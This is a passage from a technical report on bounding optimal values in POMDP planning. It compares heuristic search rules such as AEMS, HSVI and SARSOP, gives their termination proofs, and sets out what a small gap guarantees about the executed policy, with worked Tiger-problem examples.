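Krale and colleagues combine interpolation with delayed information. Their tighter informed bound treats the belief after one growl as a mixture of the two certain beliefs, with weights 0.85 and 0.15. An optimised version uses the mixture with the lowest value, which is the one above that gives even odds a weight of 0.3. This gives the agent less information and lowers the Tiger bound from 49.6 to 40.5. A rule that favours uncertain beliefs when choosing the mixture needs less computation and gives the same bound here.

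The next table shows the search depth sufficient for ε = 1 under each upper bound. Each depth comes from the depth formula, using the largest gap over all beliefs the agent can reach from even odds.

| Source of the upper bound | Upper bound at even odds | Depth if L is always listening | Depth if L is the controller that opens at a lead of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observed problem | 200 | 106 | 102 |
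| QMDP | 189 | 106 | 101 |
| Fast informed bound | 87.2 | 93 | 83 |
| Tighter informed bound | 49.6 | 85 | 67 |
| Optimised version | 40.5 | 83 | 60 |

When the upper bound is 200, even a perfect lower bound reduces the search depth by only four levels, because most of the gap lies above the optimal value. QMDP doesn't reduce the depth in the first column, since its value is still almost 200 at beliefs close to certainty. Depth depends on the logarithm of the gap, so every row still needs more than a handful of steps. However, each level removed cuts the size of the full tree by a constant factor.

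A loose upper bound can still rank the actions correctly. Under QMDP, listening is worth 189 at every Tiger belief. Opening the better door is worth 145 at even odds, 183.5 at a lead of one and 196.7 at a lead of two. An agent that picked the action with the highest value would follow the optimal policy, even though these values are up to ten times too high.

Krale and colleagues give a small guessing problem in which QMDP and the fast informed bound both rank a useless action above the optimal one. The agent can guess which of two equally likely states it is in, earning 1 if it is right, or it can wait, which reveals nothing and switches the state with probability 0.2. Guessing at once is optimal, with a value of 0.5. When γ = 0.95, waiting has a value of 0.95 under QMDP, which treats the state as visible after the first action, and 0.76 under the fast informed bound.

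### Dropping and revealing observations in parts of the tree

The bounds so far apply one assumption at every belief below the fringe. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) applies its assumptions at selected beliefs inside the tree. The lower bound assumes that the agent chooses its next action at those beliefs without using the observation, and the upper bound assumes that it sees the true state there. The agent plans as usual at all other beliefs.

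The proof compares the policies available to the agent. A policy that discards some observations is also a policy for the original problem, so the best such policy achieves at most the optimal value. An agent that sees the state at some beliefs can imitate any ordinary policy, so its best value is at least the optimal value. The original result covers a finite number of steps without discounting, but the comparison also holds with discounting because it does not depend on how the rewards are weighted.

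The three-step Tiger problem is a small example of the method. When the agent uses every growl, listening first is worth 2.31 and opening a door first is worth −46.85. Suppose we simplify only the belief after the first action. If the agent listens and discards the first growl, it can't hear two more growls from one side than the other in time to act on them, so it does best to listen three times, for −1 − 0.95 − 0.90 = −2.85. If it instead learns where the tiger is after listening once, it opens the safe door and then listens, for −1 + 9.5 − 0.90 = 7.60. Listening first is therefore worth between −2.85 and 7.60. An agent that opens a door first and then learns where the tiger is gets at most −45 + 9.5 − 0.90 = −36.40. The simplified trees are therefore enough to prove that listening is the better first action, although their bounds on its value are more than ten points apart.

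When the bounds overlap, Kong and Indelman restore the ordinary observations at more beliefs and recalculate the bounds. Each restoration can only tighten them, and once every belief uses the ordinary observations, both bounds equal the true value. In a navigation problem, a version that estimates the bounds by sampling cut the running time from 346 to 21 seconds. Its average reward was 12.50, against 12.64 for the standard method. The closeness of the rewards is reassuring, but sampled bounds hold only with a certain probability.

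### Discarding actions before the gap closes

Bounds on individual actions let the search ignore parts of the tree. If U(b, a) is below L(b, a′), then even the best continuation after a is worth less than what the agent can secure with a′. The search can then prune the tree by dropping a and every belief below it, without affecting the optimal value at b.

After the first expansion of the Tiger tree, opening a door is worth at most 145 and listening at least −20, so the search cannot prune any action. With a full search from these bounds, the gap between each action's upper and lower bounds after D levels is 220 × 0.95^D. The true values of listening and opening differ by 45.97, so their ranges separate once the gap falls below roughly that amount, at depth 31. The search can then discard both doors at the root, but the gap there is still about 45, and reducing it to at most 1 takes 75 more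 levels.

Better fringe bounds let the search discard suboptimal actions sooner. Suppose L comes from the controller that opens a door at a lead of two, so that listening is worth at least 19.37 after one expansion. Opening a door leads back to even odds, where the fast informed bound is 87.2, so opening is worth at most −45 + 0.95 × 87.2 = 37.8. This is above 19.37, so the search cannot yet rule out opening. The tighter informed bound of 49.6 reduces the limit to 2.1, and the search can discard both doors immediately.

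The rule also misses some actions that are plainly bad. After a growl from the left, opening the left door has an expected immediate reward exactly 77 lower than opening the right one, and both actions return the belief to even odds. With value bounds of −20 and 200 at the fringe, the left door's range is −102.5 to 106.5 and the right door's is −25.5 to 183.5. These ranges overlap because comparing them allows the same future belief to have a different value under each action. A planner that checks for shared successors can discard the left door at once, while one that compares only the ranges has to keep searching until the gap between the bounds at that belief is below about 81.

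## Which search orders are certain to stop with a small enough gap?

A full search of the Tiger tree to depth 106 is certain to bring the gap down to 1, but it expands every belief up to that depth, including those that follow from a poor action or an unlikely sequence of growls. A best-first search expands one fringe belief at a time and recomputes the bounds above it before choosing the next. With a good selection rule, it can reach the same gap after far fewer expansions, but with a bad one it can keep expanding one part of the tree forever while a loose bound elsewhere keeps the gap at the root large.

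### Satia and Lave's rule

The finite-search result goes back to Satia and Lave, whose 1973 paper *Markovian Decision Processes with Probabilistic Observation of States* presents an implicit enumeration algorithm, meaning one that rules out many options without examining each of them. Hansen credits them with the finding that a finite search is enough for an ε-optimal policy from the belief at the root. As Ross and colleagues describe the algorithm in their survey, it prunes inferior actions and gives each remaining fringe belief the score

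γ^d × (probability of the observations on the path) × (U − L)

Here d is the depth of the belief, and the probability is conditional on the agent taking the actions on the path. The search expands the belief with the highest score.

If the actions on the path set the bounds at every level, the score equals this belief's contribution to the gap at the root.

In the Tiger tree with fringe bounds of −20 and 200, the first expansion produces six beliefs below the root, each with a score of 0.95 × 0.5 × 220 = 104.5. The two that come from listening account for the whole root gap of 209. The four that come from opening a door contribute nothing to it at this stage, because listening has both the higher upper bound and the higher lower bound. Satia and Lave's rule still ranks all six equally. Under this rule, the search expands at least 28 beliefs below the root's two door actions before it expands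 a belief where the first two growls contradict each other, because that belief has a score of only 25.3.

### Adding weights for the actions

Washington's BI-POMDP (1997) avoids the beliefs below the doors. From the root, it takes the action with the highest upper bound at every belief and follows all of that action's observations down to the fringe beliefs, which this report calls relevant. Ross and colleagues point out that expanding a relevant belief is the only way to lower the upper bound at the root. BI-POMDP expands the relevant belief with the largest gap, regardless of its depth or probability.

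Anytime error minimisation search (AEMS), which Ross and Chaib-draa introduced in 2007, combines the two ideas. It multiplies Satia and Lave's score by a weight for each action on the path, an estimate of the probability that the action is optimal. There are two versions:

- AEMS2 gives a weight of 1 to the action with the highest upper bound and 0 to all others, so it considers only relevant beliefs. Hansen had already used this rule in 1998.
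- AEMS1 spreads the weight over all actions that the search has not pruned. It treats the true value of an action as equally likely to lie anywhere between its bounds, which makes the weight proportional to (U(b, a) − L(b))² / (U(b, a) − L(b, a)).

In the Tiger tree, AEMS2 expands the two beliefs that follow the first growl, but not those that follow opening a door at the root. This produces four relevant beliefs at depth two. The two with a two-growl lead score 74.0 each, and the two at even odds score 25.3 each. The four scores add up to 198.6, which is the root gap after two full levels of search. AEMS2 next expands both beliefs with a two-growl lead, where opening a door now has the highest upper bound, 196.7 against 189 for listening. The four beliefs that follow an opened door score 35.1 each, so the search expands them before the even-odds beliefs one level up.

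### Why the search has to stop

In 2007 Ross and colleagues proved that AEMS reaches a root gap of at most ε after finitely many expansions if its weights meet a simple condition. There must be a fixed number w above zero such that, in every tree and at every belief whose gap exceeds ε, the action with the highest upper bound has a weight of at least w. The proof compares the scores of shallow and deep beliefs, and a slightly simplified version follows.

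1. Let G be the largest gap any fringe belief can have, and choose a depth D at which γ^D G is at most ε. In the Tiger problem G is 220 and D is 106 for ε = 1.
2. Follow the actions with the highest upper bounds down from the root. If every path either gets to depth D or meets a belief with a gap of at most ε, then the root gap is at most ε too, because it is no larger than an average of the discounted gaps at those points.
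3. So as long as the root gap exceeds ε, there is a relevant fringe belief above depth D with a gap of more than ε, and the same is true of the gap at every belief on the path to it. The score of such a belief cannot be arbitrarily small. Its discount is at least γ^D, each action on its path has a weight of at least w, and only finitely many observation sequences are that short, so one of them has the smallest probability. Multiplying these limits together with ε gives a positive number m that the score always exceeds.
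4. A belief at depth d scores at most γ^d G. Below some depth D′ this is less than m, so the search never expands a belief that deep while the root gap is above ε.
5. There are finitely many beliefs above depth D′, and the search expands each of them at most once. It therefore has to stop.

The depth D′ can be far greater than D. In the Tiger tree, the least likely sequence of 105 growls has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷. With weights of 1 and a gap of 220 at every fringe belief, the argument rules out only expansions deeper than about 2,200.

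AEMS2 meets the condition with w = 1. So does Satia and Lave's rule, if we read it as giving a weight of 1 to every action that survives pruning. At a belief with a positive gap, the action with the highest upper bound always survives, because its upper bound equals the belief's upper bound, which is above the lower bound. These weights can add up to more than 1, but the proof only requires each to be at most 1. For AEMS1, Ross and colleagues derive a minimum weight of ε²/(|A| G²), where |A| is the number of actions. In the Tiger problem with ε = 1, this is only 1/145,200, but that is enough for the proof.

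The minimum weight has to be fixed in advance. The survey by Ross and colleagues requires only that the weight be positive, which would allow rules that fail. Suppose the weight of the action with the highest upper bound halves every time the search expands a belief elsewhere. The weight never reaches zero, but if the search is going down another branch where each observation is certain, the scores there fall by only 5 per cent per level, so the search may never return to that action.

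### Rules that can run forever

BI-POMDP's rule has a similar weakness, because the largest gap may always be in the same branch. The survey by Ross and colleagues lists BI-POMDP's guarantee as holding only when the graph of beliefs has no cycles.

Here is an invented illustration with a cycle. The first observation leads to belief A or belief B with equal probability, and there is only one action at each, so pruning cannot help. At A the starting bounds are 0 and 10, and a single expansion shows that the value is exactly 0. At B the agent waits forever for a reward of 0, and the search assigns bounds of −10 and 10 to each new copy of B. The gap at the end of B's branch is always 20 and the gap at A is 10, so a search that picks the largest gap never expands A. With γ = 0.95, the root gap after n expansions on B's branch is

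0.95 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 × 0.95ⁿ)

which never falls below 4.75. If ε is 1, the search runs forever.

When the score includes the discount, B's branch scores lower than A after 14 expansions, since 9.5 × 0.95¹⁴ = 4.63 is less than A's score of 4.75. The search then expands A, and the root gap falls below 1 once the search has expanded 44 beliefs on B's branch.

Observation probabilities alone would not have helped. Both branches have probability one half, and the waiting agent's later observations are certain, so the scores would be 10 and 5 at every depth. A rule that uses the discount but not the probabilities does stop, because all five steps of the proof still work when every probability is replaced by 1. The probabilities speed up the search by keeping it away from beliefs that the agent will hardly ever hold.

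Another rule, searching below the action with the highest lower bound (the best action found so far), can fail. Smith and Simmons explain that if this action is suboptimal, more search below it can only raise its lower bound, so the search may never reveal that another action is better.

The rule can fail even when it picks the optimal action every time. Suppose that in the Tiger problem the lower bound comes from the optimal controller and the upper bound at the fringe is 200. The action with the highest lower bound is then optimal at every belief. After one growl, that action is listening, so the search never expands the beliefs that follow opening a door. The upper bound for opening a door there stays at −6.5 + 0.95 × 200 = 183.5. The upper bound at the root therefore cannot fall below −1 + 0.95 × 183.5 = 173.3, and the gap always stays above 153, although the current policy is already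 optimal.

### Heuristic search value iteration

The searches so far attach a pair of bounds to each belief in a tree. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI; Smith and Simmons, 2004) instead stores bounds that cover the whole belief space. The lower bound is a set of alpha vectors, and each update adds a vector that is a valid lower bound at every belief. The upper bound is a set of beliefs with known upper bounds, and HSVI interpolates between them. An update at one belief can therefore tighten the bounds at nearby beliefs, and it also applies wherever the same belief recurs in the tree.

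HSVI works in trials. Each trial follows a single path down from b0 and then updates the bounds at every belief on the way back up. At each belief it takes the action with the highest upper bound. It stops going down at depth t when the gap is at most

ε/γ^t

The target gap at depth t is εγ^(-t), which grows with depth because each backup toward the root multiplies the gap by γ. If all the beliefs below an action meet the target for depth t + 1, the belief above them meets the target for depth t after its update. At the root, the target is ε. For ε = 1 and γ = 0.95, the target is 1.67 at depth 10, 13 at depth 50 and 230 at depth 106. The starting gap in the Tiger problem is 220, so every belief at depth 106 meets its target before the search begins.

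To choose an observation, HSVI computes each possible next belief's excess uncertainty, which is the belief's gap minus its target. It then follows the observation with the largest product of probability and excess. Earlier searches either sampled observations at random or used probability times the whole gap. Smith and Simmons report that using the excess works better in practice, and their proof depends on it.

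For example, suppose the target gap for the next beliefs is 1. Belief X has probability 0.9 and gap 0.9, and belief Y has probability 0.1 and gap 8. Probability times gap is 0.81 for X and 0.80 for Y, so a trial that uses the whole gap goes to X and ends there, because X already meets the target. The weighted average gap is 1.61, so the belief above them still misses its target, and the next trial goes to X again. If the trial instead uses only the excess over the target, X scores −0.09 and Y scores 0.70, so the trial goes to Y.

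The termination proof depends on each trial choosing the belief with the largest weighted excess. Call a position in the tree finished once its gap meets the target for its depth. A trial turns back when it reaches a finished position. Since that position had the largest weighted excess, none of the other beliefs below the same action can have a positive excess, so they are all finished. Updating the belief directly above them then finishes it too, so each trial finishes at least one previously unfinished position. With HSVI's starting bounds, a gap never grows, so a finished position stays finished.

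The number of positions down to the maximum depth t_max is finite, and a trial makes at most t_max updates. This gives Smith and Simmons an explicit limit on the total number of updates:

t_max × [ (|A| |O|)^(t_max + 1) − 1 ] / ( |A| |O| − 1 )

In the Tiger problem, |A| |O| is 6 and t_max is 106, so the limit is about 4 × 10⁸⁴. Smith and Simmons call the limit conservative and say that HSVI is much faster in practice.

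The first Tiger trial suggests one reason. It starts with bounds of −20 and 200. Each round consists of two listens that give the same growl, followed by opening a door, which returns the belief to even odds. After 35 such rounds and one more listen, the trial reaches depth 106. If the search always breaks ties between growls in favor of the same side, the 106 updates on the way back take place at only three beliefs. Each update starts from bounds that the previous ones have improved, whereas an ordinary tree would hold a separate copy of the belief for each of the 106 updates.

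Interpolating the upper bound relies on V* being convex, which can fail if the reward depends on the belief itself. For example, a privacy application may reward the agent for keeping an observer uncertain. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) gives HSVI another way to share bounds between beliefs. If the reward changes at a limited rate as the belief changes, so does the optimal value, and a bound at one belief then implies a somewhat looser bound at any nearby belief. Molloy gives a finite limit on the value's rate of change over an infinite horizon for every discount factor below 1, whereas earlier results did so only for discount factors below 0.5.

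### SARSOP

An agent that acts optimally usually reaches far fewer beliefs than one that may take any action. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) tries to concentrate its search on the beliefs reached by acting optimally. Knowing these beliefs amounts to knowing the solution, so SARSOP uses its bounds to approximate them and improves the approximation as it runs.

Like HSVI, SARSOP follows one path at a time and takes the action with the highest upper bound. It differs mainly in when it ends a path. It continues past HSVI's stopping point if values already computed for similar beliefs suggest that the lower bound at the root could rise. Otherwise, it can stop early, even at a belief with a wide gap, if the upper bound there is already low enough for the root to meet its target. SARSOP also discards sampled beliefs reached through actions it has found to be inferior, and alpha vectors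 that are not the best near any remaining sample, so later updates take less computation.

SARSOP runs until the root gap reaches a preset size or time runs out. Kurniawati and colleagues do not prove that the gap always reaches that size. The rule for choosing observations in their pseudocode uses probability times the whole gap, so HSVI's termination argument does not apply without changes.

The 2008 SARSOP experiments compare rewards and running times, not gaps. On an underwater navigation task with 2,653 states, SARSOP took 72 seconds to find a policy about as good as the one an improved version of HSVI found in 720 seconds. On RockSample[7,8], the rover problem on a 7-by-7 map with eight rocks, SARSOP was slower, taking 400 seconds while HSVI took 250.

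### How far the gaps close in practice

A guarantee that a search will stop is little indication of its progress in the first second. In their 2007 experiments, Ross and colleagues gave each search one second per action on a 2.4 GHz processor and measured how much it reduced the gap at the agent's current belief, averaged over the steps of a run. All the searches started from the same bounds. The test problems were Tag, in which a robot chases a moving target (870 states), RockSample[7,8] (12,545 states), and FieldVisionRockSample[5,7], a variant with 3,201 states and 128 possible observations.

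| Rule | Gap reduction on Tag | Gap reduction on RockSample | Gap reduction on FieldVisionRockSample | Average discounted reward on RockSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satia and Lave | 22.9% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 7.35 |
| BI-POMDP | 76.2% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 18.43 |
| AEMS1 | 49.0% | 9.5% | 12.4% | 10.30 |
| AEMS2 | 76.3% | 52.4% | 13.3% | 20.75 |

By this measure, BI-POMDP, which can run forever, matched or beat Satia and Lave's rule on all three problems. The survey attributes the poor result on RockSample to the difference between moving the rover, which has a certain outcome, and checking a rock with the sensor, which has two equally likely outcomes. Beliefs below a sequence of moves therefore had much higher scores, and in the one second available the search never looked below a check. The rover drove east to the exit without sampling any rocks, as the starting policy would have done. With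 enough time, discounting would have brought the search back to the checks.

The starting bounds had a large effect on these figures. In the survey, Ross and colleagues repeated the RockSample test with a lower bound that took 2,418 seconds to compute in advance. With that bound, Satia and Lave's rule reduced the gap by 16.9 per cent and earned 19.09, while AEMS2 reduced it by 57.7 per cent and earned 21.37. Ross and colleagues also tested a best-first search that chooses each fringe belief by a version of HSVI's rule, and it came close to AEMS2 with both lower bounds.

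No rule reduced the gap much on FieldVisionRockSample. A single expansion can add 5 × 128 = 640 beliefs, so a search can do little in one second. More time also brings diminishing returns. When Ross and colleagues ran the searches for 1,000 seconds from the starting belief of RockSample[7,8], most of the reduction came in the first few seconds.

Older results show that a policy can be good while its gap is still wide. In 1998 Hansen's search ran out of memory on a maze with only 20 states. Its policy was worth 52.2 and the remaining gap was 25.4, which left room for a policy worth almost 50% more. In 2004 the original HSVI closed its gap on a trivial three-state problem, but on the larger problems that Smith and Simmons plotted, the gap was still open after runs of up to about three hours on an 850 MHz processor. Even so, its policies were better than the best previous ones or equal to them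 within measurement error. On Tag, HSVI took 39 seconds to match a result that point-based value iteration, which keeps only a lower bound, had reached in 180,880 seconds.

The improved version has tighter starting bounds, a faster approximate interpolation and better handling of beliefs that rule out most states. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2012; first presented in 2005) reports that the bounds met after 13 seconds on RockSample[4,4]. On Hallway2, a navigation problem, the solver quickly found a policy that looked near-optimal, but the bounds stayed loose. On Tag and on a RockSample problem with more than 100,000 states, the upper bound fell slowly and steadily, while the lower bound rose in jumps separated by long flat stretches.

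The upper bound is still often the obstacle in recent work. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* adapts HSVI to maximising the probability of reaching a goal. Both bounds converged on some benchmarks, but the search was less effective on a set of drone problems where the upper bounds were uninformative. For discounted problems, Krale and colleagues found in 2025 that starting SARSOP from their tighter upper bounds gave smaller gaps in less time on a wide range of benchmarks, with more benefit at higher discount factors.

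## What does a small gap certify about the policy that is carried out?

A small gap places the optimal value between two nearby numbers, but it does not by itself say how well the agent will do. The conclusion that the agent's loss is at most ε rests on three premises:

1. The optimal value V*(b0) is at most the upper bound U(b0).
2. The gap U(b0) − L(b0) is at most ε.
3. The policy that the agent carries out is worth at least L(b0) from b0.

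The loss is V*(b0) minus the value of the policy at b0. It is at most ε if V*(b0) is at most U(b0), the gap U(b0) − L(b0) is at most ε, and the policy's value is at least L(b0). The search proves the first two conditions. The third needs a separate argument, because L(b0) is only a value that some policy can obtain, and the agent may follow a different one.

The premise can fail even when the agent chooses its actions by the lower bound. The following example adapts one from *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2012). An agent is in a waiting room and always knows where it is. It can stay, with a reward of −0.94 per step, or leave, with a reward of 0, for a second room where every reward is 0. The optimal value is therefore 0 in both rooms. Suppose the planner has valid upper bounds of 0 for both rooms, and valid lower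 bounds of 0 for the waiting room and −1 for the second room. With γ = 0.95, one expansion gives staying a lower bound of −0.94 + 0.95 × 0 = −0.94 and leaving a lower bound of 0.95 × (−1) = −0.95. The gap at the start is now 0.94, so a search with ε = 1 stops.

Staying has the higher lower bound, so an agent that always takes the action with the higher lower bound will stay. The room and the bounds are then unchanged, so it never leaves, and its total loss is 0.94/0.05 = 18.8. The lower bound of −0.94 is correct, but it applies to a plan that stays once and then leaves. If the search keeps the larger of the old and new lower bounds, the gap is exactly 0, and the agent still never leaves.

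### Following the plan in the tree

The agent can satisfy the third premise by carrying out the plan behind the lower bound. At each belief in the tree, it takes the action with the highest lower bound. When it reaches the fringe, it switches to a policy whose value there is at least L.

The final policy is chosen so that this plan is worth at least L at every fringe belief. At a belief one level up, the agent collects the expected reward of its action and moves to beliefs where the plan is worth at least the lower bound. The plan is therefore worth at least the backed-up bound at that belief, and the same step applies at every level up to b0.

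In the waiting room, the plan is to stay once and then leave, for a loss of 0.94. In the Tiger problem, when the three-level search takes its fringe bound from always listening, its plan is to listen twice, open a door if the two growls agree or listen again if they do not, and then listen forever. This plan is worth exactly −14.84, the search's lower bound.

Each lower bound at the fringe needs a policy that achieves at least that value. If the bound is the smallest reward divided by 1 − γ, any policy does. If the search has kept an older, higher bound at a belief inside the tree, the agent must switch at that belief to a policy that achieves the older bound.

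The drawback is that a plan stored as a plain tree needs a separate entry for every sequence of observations. In the Tiger problem, about 4 × 10³¹ sequences can precede the 106th action.

### A lower bound that no backup lowers

The agent can avoid storing a plan by acting greedily on L. At each belief b, it takes the action that maximises R(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) L(b′). Acting greedily failed in the waiting room, but it is safe if L is uniformly improvable, which is Zhang and Zhang's term for a value function that a backup does not lower at any belief. In the waiting room, L is not uniformly improvable because a backup lowers it from 0 to −0.94.

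If L is uniformly improvable, the greedy policy is worth at least L at every belief:

1. Since a backup does not lower L, L(b) is at most the expected reward of the greedy action plus γ times the average of L at the next beliefs.
2. The same holds at each of the next beliefs. Substituting shows that L(b) is at most the expected discounted total of the first two rewards plus γ² times the average of L two steps later.
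3. After n substitutions, L(b) is at most the expected discounted total of the first n rewards plus γⁿ times an average of L.
4. L is bounded, so the last term shrinks to zero as n grows. What remains is the value of the greedy policy.

A planner can obtain such a bound from the value of a policy or from a low enough constant. Zhang and Zhang prove that the smallest reward divided by 1 − γ is low enough. They also show that any function M that lies between L and the full backup of L at every belief is uniformly improvable too. Since M is at least L, the backup of M is at least the backup of L, which is at least M.

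This condition holds when a method adds alpha vectors from backups at selected beliefs and keeps the old ones, as HSVI does to maintain its lower bound. Replacing the old vectors can violate it, because the new ones may be worse at beliefs that the search did not select. Zhang and Zhang's method therefore looks for beliefs where the new set gives a lower value than the old one, and backs those up as well.

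Smith and Simmons use uniform improvability to prove that HSVI's greedy policy has a value of at least the algorithm's lower bound. This holds throughout the run, so a user who interrupts the search still gets a policy whose loss at b0 is at most the current gap. In their experiments, each trial aimed for 95 per cent of the current gap instead of an ε fixed in advance.

The greedy policy can be much better than the lower bound guarantees. In the Tiger problem, suppose the lower bound is −20 at every belief. Every action then leads to beliefs with the same bound, so the greedy policy picks the action with the best expected immediate reward. It listens at even odds and at a lead of one, and it opens the better door at a lead of two. This policy is optimal and worth 19.37.

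### Extracting a finite-state controller

Hansen secures the third premise by building the policy during the search. The policy is a finite-state controller, and the lower bound at each belief is the controller's own value there, starting from its best memory state. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Evaluate the current controller by solving its linear equations.
2. Search forward from b0, backing up both bounds, until the lower bound at b0 rises or the gap is at most ε. In the second case, stop and return the controller.
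3. Follow the actions that set the lower bound, and find the beliefs where that bound has risen. Work through them from the fringe back to the root. Each one describes a possible memory state, with an action and a next memory state for each observation.
4. If the controller already has this memory state, leave it alone. If the new one is at least as good as an existing one in every hidden state, overwrite the existing one. Otherwise, add the new one.
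5. Delete the memory states that the controller can no longer reach from its starting one.

The Tiger problem shows why overwriting matters. In this example, the controller starts with one memory state, A, which listens forever and has value −20 wherever the tiger is. The search expands three full levels before it changes the controller.

After two growls from the left, the best plan is to open the right door and then go to A. This is worth −9 if the tiger is on the left and −119 if it is on the right. Because −119 is worse than −20, the algorithm adds a memory state. After one growl from the left, the best plan is to listen, then go to the door-opening state if the next growl is also from the left and to A otherwise. This is worth −11.1 or −34.1 in the same two cases, so it also becomes a new state. The algorithm adds two mirror-image states for growls from the right.

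At the root, the plan is to listen and then go to the one-growl state for the side heard. This plan is worth −14.84 wherever the tiger is, compared with −20 for A, so the algorithm overwrites A with it. The other memory states already lead back to A, so after an opened door or a pair of conflicting growls, the controller now starts again instead of listening forever. The next evaluation gives the new five-state controller a value of 19.37, which is optimal, compared with −14.84 for the plan in the tree.

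An agent that runs the controller does not need to update a belief, because each observation determines the next memory state. Hansen proves that the algorithm finds an ε-optimal controller for b0 after finitely many steps.

A search that needs only finitely many steps can still run out of memory, as the forward search did on the 20-state maze. Policy iteration, which improves a controller for every belief at once, did worse there. Its second round took two minutes and produced a controller with 172 memory states, a value of 34.3 from a uniform starting belief, and an error bound of 539.7. The third round had not finished after 20 hours. The forward search's controller had only 96 memory states, a value of 52.2, and a remaining gap of 25.4.

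These figures put the optimal value between 52.2 and 77.6. The 172-state controller's loss from the same belief is therefore between 17.9 and 43.3, far below the bound of 539.7 that policy iteration could certify.

### Planning afresh at every step

An agent that searches again after each observation does not carry out a whole plan. Suppose every search ends with a gap of at most ε, and the agent takes the action a with the highest lower bound. Then L(b, a) = L(b), and

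Q*(b, a) ≥ L(b, a) = L(b) ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V*(b) − ε

Each action is therefore ε-optimal, but these small losses add up. The loss of a policy at b is the loss from its action, V*(b) − Q*(b, a), plus γ times its average loss at the next belief. Applying this at every step shows that the total loss is the expected discounted sum of the losses from the individual actions. If each of these is at most ε, the total is at most

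ε + γε + γ²ε + ... = ε/(1 − γ)

which is 20ε at γ = 0.95. The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* prove a more general result that includes this limit as a special case.

The agent in the waiting room comes close to the limit. At every step, its search finds a plan with a gap of 0.94, and its total loss is 20 times that gap. This can happen even when the search starts from a uniformly improvable fringe bound, because a best-first search can examine the beliefs that follow staying in more detail than those that follow leaving, and again rank staying higher.

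In other problems, the limit overstates the loss. The Tiger policy that opens a door at a lead of three loses 0.70 at its worst action, so the limit is about 14. Its loss from even odds is only 3.11, because the agent is often at other leads, where it acts optimally.

Reducing each gap to 0.05 would again guarantee a total loss of at most 1. A full search of the Tiger tree with fringe bounds of −20 and 200 would then have to reach depth 164 instead of 106.

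A remedy that takes less computation is to keep the old plan unless the new one has a lower bound at least as high at the current belief. The agent's plan initially guarantees L(b0), and after each observation the rest of the plan guarantees some amount at the new belief. If we discount the average of these amounts by one step and add the expected immediate reward, the result is at least the previous guarantee. Switching plans only when the guarantee does not fall preserves this inequality, so the substitution argument for uniform improvability applies again. The agent's total expected reward is therefore at least L(b0), and its loss is at most the first gap. In the waiting room, the agent stays once. The rest of its old plan is to leave, which is worth 0, while the new plan's lower bound is −0.94, so the agent leaves.

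An online search can make this comparison unnecessary. Ross and colleagues describe searches that keep the part of the tree below the new belief and expand it further. This saves work, and if the fringe bound is uniformly improvable, further expansion never reduces the lower bounds kept from the previous step. With such a fringe bound, a full search to the same depth at every step is also safe, even if the agent discards the old tree, because the agent then acts greedily on a function that is itself uniformly improvable.

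The losses do not accumulate if the agent proves at each step that its action is optimal. Kong and Indelman give conditions under which the agent can also skip some searches. They use the bounds from the current search to bound the values of actions at later steps. If these bounds show that the same action is best whatever the agent observes, the agent can take that action without searching again. In the Tiger problem, listening is optimal after either first growl, so an agent at even odds can listen twice before it needs a new search.

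### Acting on an estimate of the optimal value

If an agent acts greedily on an estimate within δ of V*, its loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ), which is 38δ when γ = 0.95. Singh and Yee give a short proof in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. Their bound tightens an earlier one by Bertsekas by a factor of γ.

The estimate affects an action's computed value only through the next beliefs, so the error in that value is at most γδ. At worst, the optimal action is undervalued by γδ and another is overvalued by γδ, so the greedy action can be worse than the optimal one by up to 2γδ. As with replanning, adding up the discounted loss over all steps multiplies this bound by 1/(1 − γ), giving 2γδ/(1 − γ).

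A small change to the waiting room example shows that the limit is tight. Suppose staying gives a reward of −1.89, and the estimated values are 1 for the waiting room and −1 for the second room. Both estimates are within 1 of the optimal value, 0. Staying appears to be worth −1.89 + 0.95 = −0.94 and leaving −0.95, so the agent stays forever and loses 37.8 in total discounted reward.

Better-behaved estimates have stronger guarantees:

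| Estimate, within δ of V* at every belief | Largest possible loss | At γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| May be too high or too low | 2γδ/(1 − γ) | 38δ |
| Valid lower bound | γδ/(1 − γ) | 19δ |
| Uniformly improvable lower bound | γδ | 0.95δ |

The limit for valid lower bounds follows from a result of Scherrer, which replaces 2δ with the difference between the largest and smallest errors. If the estimate is never too high, this difference is at most δ. Smith and Simmons state the limit for uniformly improvable bounds. For these bounds, the greedy policy has a value of at least the backup of L, and a backup reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

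Smith and Simmons also allow the error to grow with the number of steps needed to reach a belief. For example, if the error at a belief t steps away is at most δ × 0.95^(−t/2), it can be as large as 3.6δ at 50 steps and 13δ at 100. The loss from b0 is then at most about 77δ, roughly double the bound when the error is at most δ at every belief.

The difference between following a plan and repeating its first step also appears in value iteration. Suppose every round introduces an error of at most η at each belief. After many rounds, the policy that acts greedily on the last estimate can lose up to 2γη/(1 − γ)², which is 760η at γ = 0.95. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) proves that this bound cannot be improved for that policy, and proposes keeping the greedy policy from every round. The agent uses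 the latest policy for its first action, the one before it for the second, and so on back to the first round, then repeats the cycle. After many rounds, its loss is at most 2γη/(1 − γ), or 38η. The computation is the same, but the agent follows the sequence of decisions that the estimates describe.

### Stopping when a backup changes little

A planner usually cannot measure the distance δ because V* is unknown. It can measure the Bellman residual r, the largest change that a backup makes to the estimate V at any belief. Each further backup changes the estimate by at most γ times as much as the one before, so V is within r/(1 − γ) of V*, and the backed-up estimate is within γr/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, these bounds are 20r and 19r.

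The same argument applies to the greedy policy's own value. The greedy policy chooses the actions that set the backup, so repeating the backup with these actions fixed starts with the same change and converges to the policy's value. That value is therefore also within 19r of the backed-up estimate. The optimal value may be 19r above the estimate and the policy's value 19r below it, so the loss is at most

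2γr/(1 − γ)

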